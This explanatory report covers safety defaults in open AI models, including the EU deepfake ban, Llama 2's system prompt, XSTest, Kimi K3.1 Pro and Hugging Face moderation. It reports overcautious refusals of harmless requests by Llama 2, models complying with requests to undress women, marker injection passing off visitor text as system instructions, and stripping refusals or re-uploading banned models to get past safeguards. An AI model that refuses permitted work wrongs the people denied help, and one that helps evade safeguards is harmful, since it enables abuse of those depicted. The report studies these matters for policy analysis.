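| It has another purpose, but it can foreseeably and repeatedly make such material without significant technical modification, and its safeguards are inadequate | Yes |
| The same system with reasonable and adequate safeguards | No |
| It can make such material only after significant technical modification | No |

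The second row is the important one for safety defaults. Under the Act, a lack of safeguards counts only if the system can also readily produce such images, because an "and" joins the two conditions. A program that could not readily produce them would not need a filter against them. European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) says the prohibition "also" applies when a system lacks safeguards, which could suggest that this alone is enough.

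An unfiltered face-swapping tool would probably meet both conditions. Users can foreseeably supply a pornographic picture and someone's face, and the unmodified program will swap the face into the picture. The second row has no equivalent of GitHub's assurance about general-purpose tools, since it covers systems whatever their purpose.

The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists measures that could count as safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training a model to refuse, filtering its output and restricting its use. A developer may therefore add protection at almost any stage. The protection must match the state of the art and either demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently less likely. A disclaimer like ReActor's would probably not be enough by itself.

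A filter that users can switch off may not pass either. The preamble requires developers to account for foreseeable ways to bypass a safeguard "without significant technical modification". Changing one documented setting surely fits that description. It is much less certain whether deleting a few lines of source code does too, a question that matters greatly for open-source projects.

The amended Act also contains an exception that, read literally, could exempt face-swapped pornography, one of the most common kinds of sexual deepfake. Altering an image does not count as manipulation if it neither increases the exposure of intimate parts nor changes the nature of the sexual activity, and putting a new face on an existing pornographic video arguably does neither.

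The exception probably doesn't apply to face swaps. A face swap creates a realistic sexual depiction of a person who was not in the original, and the Act prohibits generating such images as well as manipulating them. The preamble's examples of exempt edits are trivial, such as changing the background or contrast. Under the preamble, a depiction can be realistic even if it doesn't fully match the person's actual appearance. A developer could still plausibly argue that the exception applies until a court or regulator settles the point.

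### How the ban treats open-source developers

Most of the AI Act does not apply to systems released under free and open-source licences. The exemption does not cover prohibited practices, so publishing the code under an open licence is not a defence to the new ban.

In April 2026, while the text was still under negotiation, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch published *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), which supported a ban but warned that it could go too far for open source. The group asked for more protection for providers who took appropriate precautions and whose systems did not explicitly facilitate sexual deepfakes. It argued that they should not be liable when other people misused or broke into those systems.

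The final law protects a provider that has adequate safeguards, even if somebody later defeats them through substantial technical work. When users get around a safeguard, the provider must take reasonable corrective measures, and the preamble takes account of how the system was released, "such as open-source releases". This makes allowance for developers who cannot recall or repair copies on other people's machines. The law offers much less protection to a developer who shipped no safeguard.

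Volunteers may escape the Act's requirements for a different reason. A provider places a system on the market only by supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays, so someone who publishes a tool purely as a hobby may fall outside that definition. FaceFusion is a less clear case because Ruhs advertises the software as free but sells installers for Windows and macOS. ReActor's README asks for donations, and the Act's definitions do not settle whether that makes a project commercial.

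A volunteer whose tool reaches businesses in the EU could face a claim even without selling anything, because the ban also covers putting a system into service. That includes supplying it directly to a professional user for first use, and the definition does not mention commerce.

This law may cover the developer more readily than the person who makes the deepfake. The AI Act defines a deployer as the person or body using a system, but excludes personal, non-professional activity. Someone who makes a sexual deepfake privately is therefore outside the Act's ban on use, although Euronews reported that the ban would affect users who exploit AI to generate such material. According to the Act's preamble, the same conduct may still break criminal law.

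## Llama 2's default system prompt and the refusals of later open-weight models

A language model's safety default can be as simple as a system prompt, a paragraph of instructions placed before the user's text. Meta shipped one with its open-weight model Llama 2 in July 2023 and stopped including it by default within weeks, after users showed that the model was refusing harmless requests.

### How a system prompt works as a default

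Each time a chat model answers, the software running it combines the system prompt, the conversation so far and the user's latest message into one text, with special markers showing where each part begins and ends. The model then continues that text, and the system prompt at the start makes some continuations more likely than others. Unlike an output filter, a system prompt doesn't check the answer afterwards.

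Llama 2's default system prompt instructed the model to give helpful, respectful and honest answers that "should not include any harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal content". It also instructed the model to be positive and socially unbiased and, if a question made no sense, to explain why instead of answering incorrectly. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's research paper on the model, lists this text as the prompt Meta used when human judges compared Llama 2 with its competitors.

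Anyone who runs Llama 2 can delete or rewrite its default system prompt, so no safety default is easier to change. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes the system prompt as optional.

A company that offers Llama 2 through a website can stop visitors from editing its system prompt, but Meta's original example scripts made this protection unreliable. The scripts joined the visitor's message to the rest of the text without checking it for special markers, so a visitor who typed those markers could pass off their own words as the company's instructions. Meta later changed the scripts to remove the markers from visitors' messages, according to a copy of its update notes on the Chinese collaboration platform OpenI.

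Deleting the prompt did not remove all of Llama 2's protections, because Meta had also trained the model's weights to refuse. One of its methods, context distillation, turned prompts into training:

1. The developers put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of a risky request.
2. They recorded the model's answer, which was usually safer than its answer without the instruction.
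3. They trained the model to give the safer answer to the same request with the instruction removed.

The method sometimes made answers vague or caused needless refusals, so the developers used it only on risky requests, and only when a separate scoring model rated the new answer higher than the old one.

### Harmless requests that Llama 2 refused

Meta knew about needless refusals before the release. Its developers wrote 210 harmless requests that contained alarming words, such as one for a recipe for "Christmas crack". The model refused between 15% and 27% of them, depending on how much safety data the developers used in training. It wrongly refused at most eight (0.05%) of a much larger set of ordinary requests.

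The paper shows how the problem grew with more safety training. The developers asked several versions of the model what "sex in a pan", a dessert, tastes like. The version trained without safety data wrongly described it as a Thai dish. The version trained with all the safety data warned against sexual activity with a pan.

Users soon published their own examples. *Llama We Doing This Again*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, collected many of them, including a refusal to speak Arabic. The post flatly rejected the 0.05% figure, and a commenter replied that Meta had claimed it only for its set of ordinary requests. The post also conceded that these were the worst examples people had found in more than a week, and that a flawed third-party service might have caused some of them.

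Meta's low figure and the users' complaints can both be accurate. Suppose one ordinary request in 1,000 contains a misleading word and the model refuses 40% of those. It wrongly refuses only 0.04% of ordinary requests, but people who write crime fiction or ask about video games use such words more and will be refused often.

In *Censorship is hilarious*, a Hugging Face discussion, a user complained about refusals while testing questions about a company's sick leave. The person who had repackaged the model for download suggested changing the system message, since the download instructions repeated the one from Meta. But the user was already using a custom message that did not mention safety. This suggests that some of the refusals came from the model's weights and that changing the prompt would not remove them.

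Other critics objected to the model refusing at all, so a better-calibrated prompt would not have satisfied them. The Daily Dot quoted a developer who asked why Meta did not trust users to moderate themselves, and an engineer who wanted a model to answer rather than argue.

### How Meta dropped the prompt

Meta recommended "the removal of the system prompt as the default setting" in a note on the front page of its *Llama 2* repository on GitHub. The note survives in a user's copy of the repository. Meta wrote that it had received feedback from the community on the prompt, and it gave "overly broad instructions to be cautious" as an example of what causes false refusals. Pull request 626 made the change and kept the old prompt as an example for people who wanted to experiment.

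The note attributes the decision to "evaluation and analysis" but includes no figures. Meta's staff made the decision, as they had the original one. Outsiders had no vote, but they had influence because they could run the model themselves and publish what it refused.

In its update notes, Meta said that developers should still use safety classifiers, which are separate programs that detect unsafe requests or answers, and pointed to an example in another repository. The company had replaced a protection that was on by default with one that each developer had to install, and the research on defaults suggests that many developers would not install it.

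Changing the official code also did not change every copy. *Update the prompt template* (clayp), a proposal on Hugging Face, sought to correct the instructions for one repackaged version of Llama 2. Those instructions already contained Meta's safety prompt. People who followed such instructions would keep using the prompt until the page's maintainer removed it.

### The XSTest experiment

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measured how much difference the prompt made. The researchers wrote 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, 25 in each of ten categories. Some use a word with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), and others ask about a historical event, violence in a video game or a fictional character's private details. The researchers then edited these slightly to produce 200 unsafe questions. For example, they changed a question about killing a Python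 process, which means stopping a computer program, into one about killing a person.

The researchers put the questions to the largest Llama 2 chat model with and without Meta's original system prompt. They also tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Mistral 7B, a much smaller open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI. Two of the researchers read each answer and classified it as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. A partial refusal might object to "killing time" at an airport and then suggest ways to do it. The two readers agreed on at least 93% of each model's answers.

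| Model | Safe questions refused in full | Safe questions refused in part | Unsafe questions answered in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with Meta's prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 0 of 200 |
| Llama 2 without a prompt | 14% | 15.6% | 0 of 200 |
| Mistral 7B without a prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 128 of 200 |
| Mistral 7B with a safety prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 7 of 200 |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 1 of 200 |

Llama 2 fully answered 176 of the 250 safe questions without its default system prompt and 101 with it. The model fully answered none of the unsafe questions in either case, so the prompt's only measured benefit was to turn four partial refusals of unsafe questions into full ones.

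Mistral 7B's safety prompt helped far more than Llama 2's. With it, the model fully answered 121 fewer unsafe questions, though it refused, at least in part, 43 more safe ones. The value of a safety prompt depends on what the model does without one. The two prompts had similar wording, but Llama 2 already refused the unsafe questions without a prompt, while Mistral 7B mostly did not.

Meta's prompt may still have helped against disguised requests or long conversations designed to get a model to stop refusing. XSTest does not cover these cases, because its unsafe questions are short and direct. Röttger and colleagues included the unsafe questions as a contrast to the safe ones, not as a full test of safety. The safe questions are deliberately tricky, so 38% is not an estimate of how often Llama 2 refused in everyday use.

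Without the default system prompt, Llama 2 still fully refused 60% of the safe questions set in contexts such as games and films. It explained how to build a weapon in Minecraft but not how to beat one's partner at checkers, and its refusal described such strategies as inappropriate.

Röttger and colleagues attribute this pattern to lexical overfitting, in which a model reacts to particular words and misses the meaning of the sentence. If "killing" appeared mostly in dangerous requests during safety training, the model may have learned to refuse any request containing the word. The researchers could not check this, because neither Meta nor Mistral AI had published its training data.

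They also thought some false refusals were acceptable in exchange for a significantly safer model, since refusing a harmless question does not obviously hurt anyone. A commenter on the LessWrong post warned that needless refusals would drive ordinary users to the altered copies of Llama 2 that refuse nothing, so strict safety measures in an open model could make people less safe overall. The false alarms of the Stable Diffusion filter raise the same problem. How serious it is depends on how many people switch, which the commenter did not know.

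### Mistral 7B's optional safety prompt

Mistral AI released Mistral 7B with no safety prompt in September 2023, about two months after Llama 2. It posted a link to a torrent, which shares files directly between users' computers, so not even the company could withdraw the file as long as one person kept sharing it.

Paul Röttger published the model's answers to a list of 178 questions and objected to Mistral AI's silence about safety. He told 404 Media, for its article *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot*, that the company had either not tested the model's safety or had decided not to publish the results. He thought a well-funded company had "a responsibility to be open about safety, or lack thereof", especially when it presented its model as an alternative to Llama 2. The company's paper, *Mistral 7B*, did advertise that the version trained to follow instructions beat one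 of the Llama 2 chat models.

This criticism was partly about disclosure. Röttger accepted that a company might intend to release an unmoderated model, but said it should have made that clear from the start.

Mistral AI then added to its release page that the model "does not have any moderation mechanism." The company described the model as a quick demonstration and said it looked forward to working with the community on guardrails. It had already argued, in a blog post published with the model, that open development was the surest way to fight censorship and bias.

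Röttger and his colleagues also sent Mistral AI examples of unsafe answers. Shortly afterwards, the company published its own safety prompt, which asks the model to assist "with care, respect, and truth" and to avoid harmful or prejudiced content. The prompt was in the company's documentation by 5 October, when the researchers tested the model with it on XSTest. Users had to add the prompt themselves, so anyone who ran the model with its default settings still got the version that answered 128 of the 200 unsafe questions.

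The same group of researchers thus helped lead Meta to remove a safety prompt and Mistral AI to write one. Neither model ended up with a safety prompt by default, and they behaved very differently because their weights differed.

Mistral AI's *Model weights* page later presented the arrangement as a policy. According to the page, the company does not tune its open models for safety because it wants users to develop moderation suited to their own purposes, and it refers people who want safer models to a tutorial. That is reasonable for a business with engineers, but a hobbyist who never opens the tutorial gets no moderation.

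Even so, a later version of Mistral's instruction-following model seems to have refused more. In *I just pulled the updated versions of the Mistral LLM*, a user of Ollama, a program for running models at home, compared two versions. The old one began to outline how to build a nuclear bomb, and version 0.2 refused. Ollama's short name for the model pointed to the newest version, so people who downloaded it again got the new behaviour without choosing it. The user complained that Mistral AI had barely mentioned the change. One question is weak evidence about a whole model, but the post shows how a default in the weights can change without any visible setting.

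### Refusals trained into the weights

Developers can't remove a trained refusal by deleting a system prompt, so they have to balance safety against unnecessary refusals before release. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its next generation of models, reports both how often a model gives an unsafe answer and how often it refuses a harmless request. Meta added borderline examples to the training data to teach the models to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. It found that the larger model was better at this, while the smallest needed a higher proportion of safety data to be comparably safe. Meta also supplied Llama Guard, a separate classifier that developers can run alongside the model.

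By the time of Llama 4, the system prompt had nearly the opposite purpose. *Suggested System Prompt*, a page that reproduces Meta's recommended text, introduces it as a way to reduce false refusals and "preachy" language. The new prompt tells the model to be a companionable conversationalist who understands that people sometimes just want to chat or vent, whereas the 2023 prompt listed kinds of content to avoid.

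How developers write the training examples also affects how often a model refuses safe questions. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares safety training on answers that only state a refusal with training on answers that only give the reasons. A version of Llama 3.1 trained on 1,024 plain refusals complied with 24% of XSTest's safe questions, while a version trained on the same number of explanations complied with 71%. Both complied with 3% or less of the harmful requests in two other tests. Much of the trade-off that XSTest exposed may therefore come from crude training, which developers can improve without giving up much safety.

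### OpenAI's gpt-oss models

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. It had trained them to refuse requests for things such as hate speech or help with crimes. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) calls safety "foundational" to the company's approach to open models. The models' Apache 2.0 licence lets people retrain them to weaken those refusals.

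Complaints about excessive refusals followed quickly. VentureBeat reported that gpt-oss-120b complied with fewer than 40% of the requests in SpeechMap, a test that covers politically sensitive, biased and disallowed material. That placed it near the bottom of comparable open models. XSTest's safe questions are all harmless, but some of SpeechMap's requests may be reasonable to refuse, so the two tests' figures are not directly comparable. The SpeechMap figure also does not measure how many of gpt-oss-120b's refusals were mistakes.

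Some early impressions may also have been unfair to the models. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, thezvi mentioned reports that many people had configured them incorrectly.

OpenAI decided which requests the models would refuse. The company says it developed the models with feedback from the open-source community, so outsiders had some part in the project before release, but this general statement does not show that they influenced the refusals.

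In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight safety classifiers based on its gpt-oss models. A developer writes a content policy in ordinary language, and the classifier checks whether a text breaks it. A forum for gamers and a children's learning app can use the same classifier with different rules. Developers can also revise the policy without retraining the classifier, much as they could edit Llama 2's system prompt.

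The classifiers did not resolve the complaints about over-refusal, though, because they can block more material but cannot make gpt-oss answer a question that its weights lead it to refuse. They are also absent by default, since a developer has to download and connect them.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removal of hacking material

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about three trillion parameters. The company reported that it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data, to limit what the model could do as well as what it would agree to do. Stability AI took a similar approach when it removed sexual images from its training data.

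Tests of the earlier Kimi K3 had given the company reason to doubt that refusals were reliable. TechInformed reported that government testers found K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. According to The Decoder, Britain's AI Security Institute warned that the growing hacking abilities of open models created "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

Moonshot AI removed cybersecurity data from mid-training and cybersecurity tasks from reinforcement learning, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a Korean summary of its announcement. Mid-training is a stage between the first broad training and the final tuning. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

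*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of Moonshot's test of the ability to exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Share of hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only about a sixth of its improvement over K3, and the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3 did. General programming skill probably explains much of the remaining improvement, since finding and exploiting a flaw takes many of the same skills as fixing one. The released model came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents, so Moonshot AI kept the skills that most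 of its customers want.

The company's stated aim was only to avoid publishing open weights that would extend the absolute limit of cyber capabilities, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Reuters report. The cuts made a difference by that standard, because K3.1 Pro scored below DeepSeek's open model on this test and would have beaten it without them. The standard is also relative, because it permits a more dangerous model whenever a competitor has already released something comparable.

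Moonshot AI chose the aim, the material to remove and the test without involving users or publishing a proposal for comment. The decision also affects defenders. The company itself argues that open models let more organisations check their own software for flaws, and weakening a model's hacking skills makes it less useful for that work.

Governments may have had more influence than users. InternetUA also reports that about a week before the announcement, China proposed export controls on AI technology for generating malicious software. That proposal is very unlikely to have caused cuts made during training, but the company may have expected such rules.

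TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that Moonshot AI published the weights on Hugging Face in early November. Anyone with suitable hacking material and enough computing power can now try to train the missing skills back in. Retraining a model of three trillion parameters takes far more hardware than a hobbyist owns, but a criminal group or a government could rent it.

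## GPT-4chan and models without refusals on Hugging Face

Meta, OpenAI and Moonshot AI each decided what their own models would refuse. But other people can retrain an open-weight model to refuse less, or train one that never learned to refuse. The platform that hosts such a model largely determines how easily the public can get it. In June 2022, Hugging Face had to decide how much access to allow to a model called GPT-4chan, before it had a content policy that covered models.

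### What Yannic Kilcher released

Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, made GPT-4chan by fine-tuning GPT-J, an existing open-weight language model, on a published dataset of posts from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum. Many users of the board express racist, antisemitic and misogynist views. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) puts the dataset at more than 130 million posts.

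Kilcher then let bots running the model post on the same board without identifying them as bots. They wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days, according to a chronology by Andrey Kurenkov in The Gradient (2022), an online AI magazine. On 3 June Kilcher published a video about the project. He also released the model on Hugging Face, code for running it on a server, and a website where anyone could talk to it. He did not release the code for the bots.

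GPT-4chan had no refusals or filter, and its only protection was the model card. Kilcher, who had already used the model on a public forum, warned in the card that it would very likely produce hate speech and strongly recommended against using it in the real world without strict limits.

One person tested the demo four times with harmless tweets as prompts and got offensive or wildly inappropriate output three times. One reply was a single racial slur. Another turned a sentence about climate change into an antisemitic conspiracy theory.

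### From a warning to a block

The argument took place largely on the model's page, in a thread titled *Decision to Post*. KCramer, who opened the thread, accepted the decision to train the model but asked why Kilcher had let it post unfiltered. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and safety researcher, wrote that the model should not be freely accessible. She proposed the system that medical researchers use for sensitive data, in which applicants register, describe their research and sign an agreement.

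Kilcher replied that Hugging Face was only storage space and the wrong place for the debate. He asked for a concrete example of harm that people could not also cause with older models or "a simple database of swear words". Kurenkov compared this to releasing a malware toolkit and pointing out a few days later that nobody had demonstrated any damage.

Kilcher was right to judge GPT-4chan by how much it added to what people could already do. But he asked for too much evidence when he demanded a documented case of harm. A host has to decide before most of the harm could happen, and anonymous posts are hard to trace to a particular model. The release also saved work for people who could program but did not know how to train a model.

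Hugging Face tightened access in stages:

1. It kept the model available for download but disabled the widget that let visitors try it in a browser. Clément Delangue, the chief executive, wrote that staff had agreed to this after much internal debate, provided that the model card and video clearly warned about the model's problems.
2. Commenters objected that the widget was the smaller danger, because someone with the downloaded model could generate far more text automatically. Several wanted Hugging Face to suspend downloads until it could restrict them.
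3. On 7 June the company introduced gating, which makes people meet conditions before they can download a model. Delangue said the engineers had rushed out a first version that morning, as Fortune (2022) reported.
4. Soon afterwards, the company disabled access to the model altogether.

By then people had downloaded GPT-4chan more than 1,400 times. In the same thread, one participant posted links to copies on other sites, so people reading about the restrictions could also learn how to avoid them.

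Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face before the release, and Lewis Tunstall, an employee, later wrote that the company should probably have asked him to wait until it had stronger guardrails. Delangue said staff would have discouraged Kilcher if he had asked, but that comment was about the bots, not the model's release.

Delangue defended the original decision because he thought the model could help people study toxic parts of the web and expose weaknesses in existing tests, since GPT-4chan had beaten GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. Kilcher presented the same result as evidence that his model was more truthful. Kurenkov pointed out that all these models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version, so a model could improve its score by answering more randomly. The result therefore supports Delangue's view that existing tests have weaknesses, but not Kilcher's claim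 that his model was more truthful.

### Why the page stayed up

In the notice it left on the page, Hugging Face called it misuse to generate harmful content with the model on any website that prohibits bots, but did not explain why it had kept the page. It probably did so because the page holds the warnings and the public argument about the model, and nobody can run a hate-speech bot from it without the files.

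Keeping the page also made it possible to reopen access. The Algorithmic Bridge, an AI newsletter, reported that Hugging Face considered the case unprecedented and looked for a way to limit access to researchers.

In its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* (2023), Hugging Face later described a scale of responses to models that its community flags as high risk.

| Response | Effect |
|---|---|
| Lower the model's visibility | The model appears less prominently in trending lists and feeds, but people can still download it |
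| Ask the owner to gate it | People must meet conditions before downloading |
| Ask the owner to make it private | The public can no longer see or download it |
| Disable access | The public can no longer download it, though a page and notice may remain |

The two middle steps are requests, so they work only if the owner cooperates or fears the last step. Hugging Face itself turned on gating for GPT-4chan.

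### The researchers' open letter

On 21 June Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University circulated a statement condemning Kilcher's deployment of GPT-4chan. By 5 July 360 people had signed it, including deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and researchers at Google, Meta and OpenAI. The signatories objected to his posting tens of thousands of hateful messages without disclosing that a bot had written them. They accepted that someone might have a good reason to train a model on toxic speech, for example to detect it.

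The signatories did not ask Hugging Face to do anything, and the company had already blocked the model. Their letter is strong evidence that AI researchers disapproved of the bots, but much weaker evidence that they wanted platforms to ban such models.

Kilcher had already called the project a prank and told The Verge that users of the board expected bots and bad language. A critical reply to the letter in Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* objected to the mass condemnation of one independent researcher. The concern about proportion is fair, since companies with far larger audiences also release flawed models, but it does not address the complaint about deception.

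### Eric Hartford's uncensored models

In 2023 the developer Eric Hartford published what he called uncensored versions of popular open models, including WizardLM. They were general assistants without the usual refusals, and he had not trained them to imitate hateful speech.

Hartford explained his reasons in a blog post, *Uncensored Models*. His main argument was that a program running on his own computer should do what he wants, as his car and toaster do. He also argued that most models reflected American values and that refusals got in the way of legitimate work, such as writing a novel with evil characters. Finally, he thought developers needed a model without built-in restrictions so that they could add their own.

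The ownership argument resembles Freedom 0, the freedom to run a program for any purpose. It gives users a good reason to change a model for their own use, but a platform that distributes the result to strangers also has to consider the people those strangers might harm. The argument that refusals block legitimate work is stronger, because Llama 2 refused many harmless questions. The last argument depends on developers adding restrictions, and the research on defaults suggests that many would not.

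In May 2023 a Hugging Face user demanded the removal of one of the WizardLM models. A Reddit post asking people to support Hartford said the same user was trying to get him fired from Microsoft. Hugging Face left the model up.

Such models have since become common. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards, according to Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026). That figure doesn't measure how many people use the models, and one developer can upload many versions. It also omits altered models that their owners did not tag.

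Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the process simply turns a model into "an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, said determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that offering the results to everyone created obvious risks. Both can be right, because an altered model has no harmful purpose of its own, but hosting it saves every user the work of removing the safeguards.

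### Intended use, known misuse and possible misuse

Gorwa and Veale describe three ways a platform can judge a model: by what the developer intended, by known misuse, or by how people could misuse it. Moderators can check intention most easily, by reading the model's title and description. Possible misuse is the hardest to judge because the platform must predict what people will do with a flexible tool.

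GPT-4chan would have failed a test of known misuse, since its own developer had demonstrated such misuse. Hartford's models could be misused, but their stated purpose was general and no comparable incident had involved them. Treating the two differently was therefore defensible, although Hugging Face had not published a rule making this distinction when it blocked GPT-4chan.

Hugging Face's policy now prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access to computers or generate malicious code. In early October 2026 it removed a model whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations, an altered version of the open-weight GLM-5.3. The removal is consistent with judging models by their intended use. But Stokel-Walker found other models on the platform that were also advertised for attacks, including one whose creators said it had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did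 not respond when asked why it had removed the GLM-5.3 version and not the others.

The developer of the removed model still offered another altered version of GLM-5.3, whose name didn't mention attacks. Users had to accept conditions to download it, and the developer claimed that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. A rule based on intention permits such a model, even if it can do almost everything the banned one could. GitHub's policy on deepfake tools has a similar weakness.

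### Moderation by public discussion

Hugging Face wrote most of its rules after GPT-4chan. Its 2021 terms of service had only reserved the right to remove anything it found concerning. A content policy of August 2022 set guidelines for comments and discussions, but left models and datasets to a "public discussion" without stating the principles for judging them. In June 2023, the company published its first single list of restricted content that also covered models. It also said it would consider where a model came from, how its developers handled it and how people had used it.

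Public discussion has advantages when no existing rule covers a model. In the GPT-4chan thread, outsiders could see Delangue's reasons, challenge them and propose an alternative. They correctly objected that the widget was the smaller danger, and Hugging Face changed its decision within days. When a user flags a model, the report also opens a discussion on the model's page, where the owner can reply.

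But a discussion has no rule for deciding who has won. Hugging Face's staff made every decision about GPT-4chan, including the final block, which followed more internal deliberation. Taking part can also expose people to abuse. After criticising the model, Oakden-Rayner received transphobic and other hateful messages, and Kilcher condemned those messages. Someone whose face appears in a sexual deepfake has even more reason to avoid a public thread about it.

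People also have to notice a model before they can discuss it. GPT-4chan attracted attention because a YouTuber with a large audience promoted it. In early 2025, v2ray's *GPT4chan-8B*, a newer model trained on 4chan posts, was on Hugging Face under a permissive licence and had two likes. The page for frzr-labs' *Yotsuba*, a later attempt to recreate GPT-4chan, offers access only to verified researchers and safety teams. The developers seem to have chosen the access rules in these cases, and a similar model could be open or restricted depending on who uploaded it.

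Hugging Face handled some politically sensitive cases with little public discussion. In 2023 it removed a model that apparently let people generate audio of the Chinese leader Xi Jinping singing. Staff cited the licence of the model's underlying software, which banned "religious and political activities". The company published a redacted version of the takedown request. After journalists reported on a draft of Gorwa and Veale's paper, the company revealed more and said that the rights holder had sent the request. It also removed a related project named after Winnie-the-Pooh, a nickname that critics use to mock Xi, without publishing any request.

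404 Media reported that Hugging Face did not remove singing models of Joe Biden. Those models may have used software under another licence, or nobody may have complained about them, so this alone does not prove bias. Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether the Chinese government was involved. They worry that a clause in one component's licence can justify removing political satire from the whole platform. GitHub, by contrast, apparently refused to remove many similar Xi voice models worldwide when Chinese authorities asked it to in 2021.

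### Civitai's ban and the re-uploaded models

Payment companies caused a much larger removal. Civitai banned sexual images of real people in 2023 but still hosted models designed to reproduce a particular person's appearance. Users could combine these with models made for pornography. Its human moderators checked new images from models of real people, but this seems to have depended on the uploader labelling the model correctly.

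In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people altogether because of pressure from payment processors, 404 Media reported. Years of criticism from journalists and researchers had not led it to do so. The payment companies had no authority over the models, but Civitai needed them to take money from its users. It deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to data from Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich.

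Civitai gave uploaders a short period before the deletions. Users had already begun organising an archive on Discord, and hundreds of people joined. They re-uploaded more than 5,000 models to Hugging Face, often under names such as "Test model", and built a separate website that matched the old models to the new pages. People browsing Hugging Face could not tell what these models were for, so public flagging or a test based on their descriptions was unlikely to catch them.

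Hugging Face's policy banned sexual content made without consent, but it did not explicitly ban models of real people. The company could therefore argue that a re-uploaded model broke no rule until someone misused it. A few of the models had an obvious lawful use, such as satire of Vladimir Putin, but most depicted female celebrities. Hugging Face knew or could have learned why Civitai had removed the models. The company did not respond to 404 Media's questions.

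That argument does not cover models that openly advertise sexual content. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models on Hugging Face explicitly designed to generate pornographic images of female celebrities, which the policy forbids. The company has enforced the policy in some cases. In early 2025, the page for TroglodyteDerivations's *Undress_AI* app showed a notice that Hugging Face had disabled the app for breaking its content policy.

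Moving 5,000 models took effort, and many of the deleted ones may never have reappeared. A platform's decision can still matter a lot when most users rely on a few sites. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) finds that a small number of models account for a disproportionate share of sexual AI video online, and a few platforms distribute most of those models' variants.

### The AI Forensics test

Hugging Face also runs models for visitors through Spaces, small apps that people can use in a browser without installing anything. The company therefore has more control over these apps than over downloaded files. The European non-profit AI Forensics examined them in three ways for *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026).

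The researchers collected popular Spaces, the apps hosted on Hugging Face's website, for 14 kinds of generative task and had a language model read the code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% of these checked their output, mostly with the Stable Diffusion safety checker, and none checked the user's prompt or uploaded picture. Hugging Face's own library had included that checker by default in 2022, but four years later almost none of these apps used it.

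An app without a filter could still be safe if its model refused harmful requests. To test this, the researchers took the models behind nine of the most prominent image-editing Spaces and gave each one plain request to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture. They did not try to get around safeguards. Seven of the nine models complied. The sample is small, but these Spaces were at the top of Hugging Face's own rankings, where ordinary visitors are likely to start.

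The third test measured demand. AI Forensics put its own image-editing Spaces on the platform, without advertising them for sexual content, and logged 1,081 different requests in a week. Every user got an error message instead of a picture. An AI model classified the requests, and the researchers checked some of its labels by hand.

| Type of request | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 |
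| Undressing or sexualising the person in the picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |

Women were the targets in 95% of the requests to undress or sexualise someone. Recognisable public figures appeared in 3.6% of requests, so a ban like Civitai's on celebrity models would not have affected most of this demand.

The researchers call the 73% a lower bound because they did not market their apps as sexual. That is reasonable when comparing them with apps that are, but the figure may overstate the share of ordinary users with such aims. The researchers deliberately did not record who sent each request, so they cannot tell whether one person reworded a failed request many times. They also could not tell how many of the pictures showed real people. Even a much lower figure would be serious, because hardly any of the Spaces they examined had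 a filter.

### Hugging Face's response

AI Forensics sent its findings to Hugging Face before publication and included some of the company's feedback. Hugging Face did not answer many questions from WIRED about its moderation before the magazine first published its story. Some pages promoting undressing services disappeared after the magazine got in touch, but it was unclear whether the two were connected.

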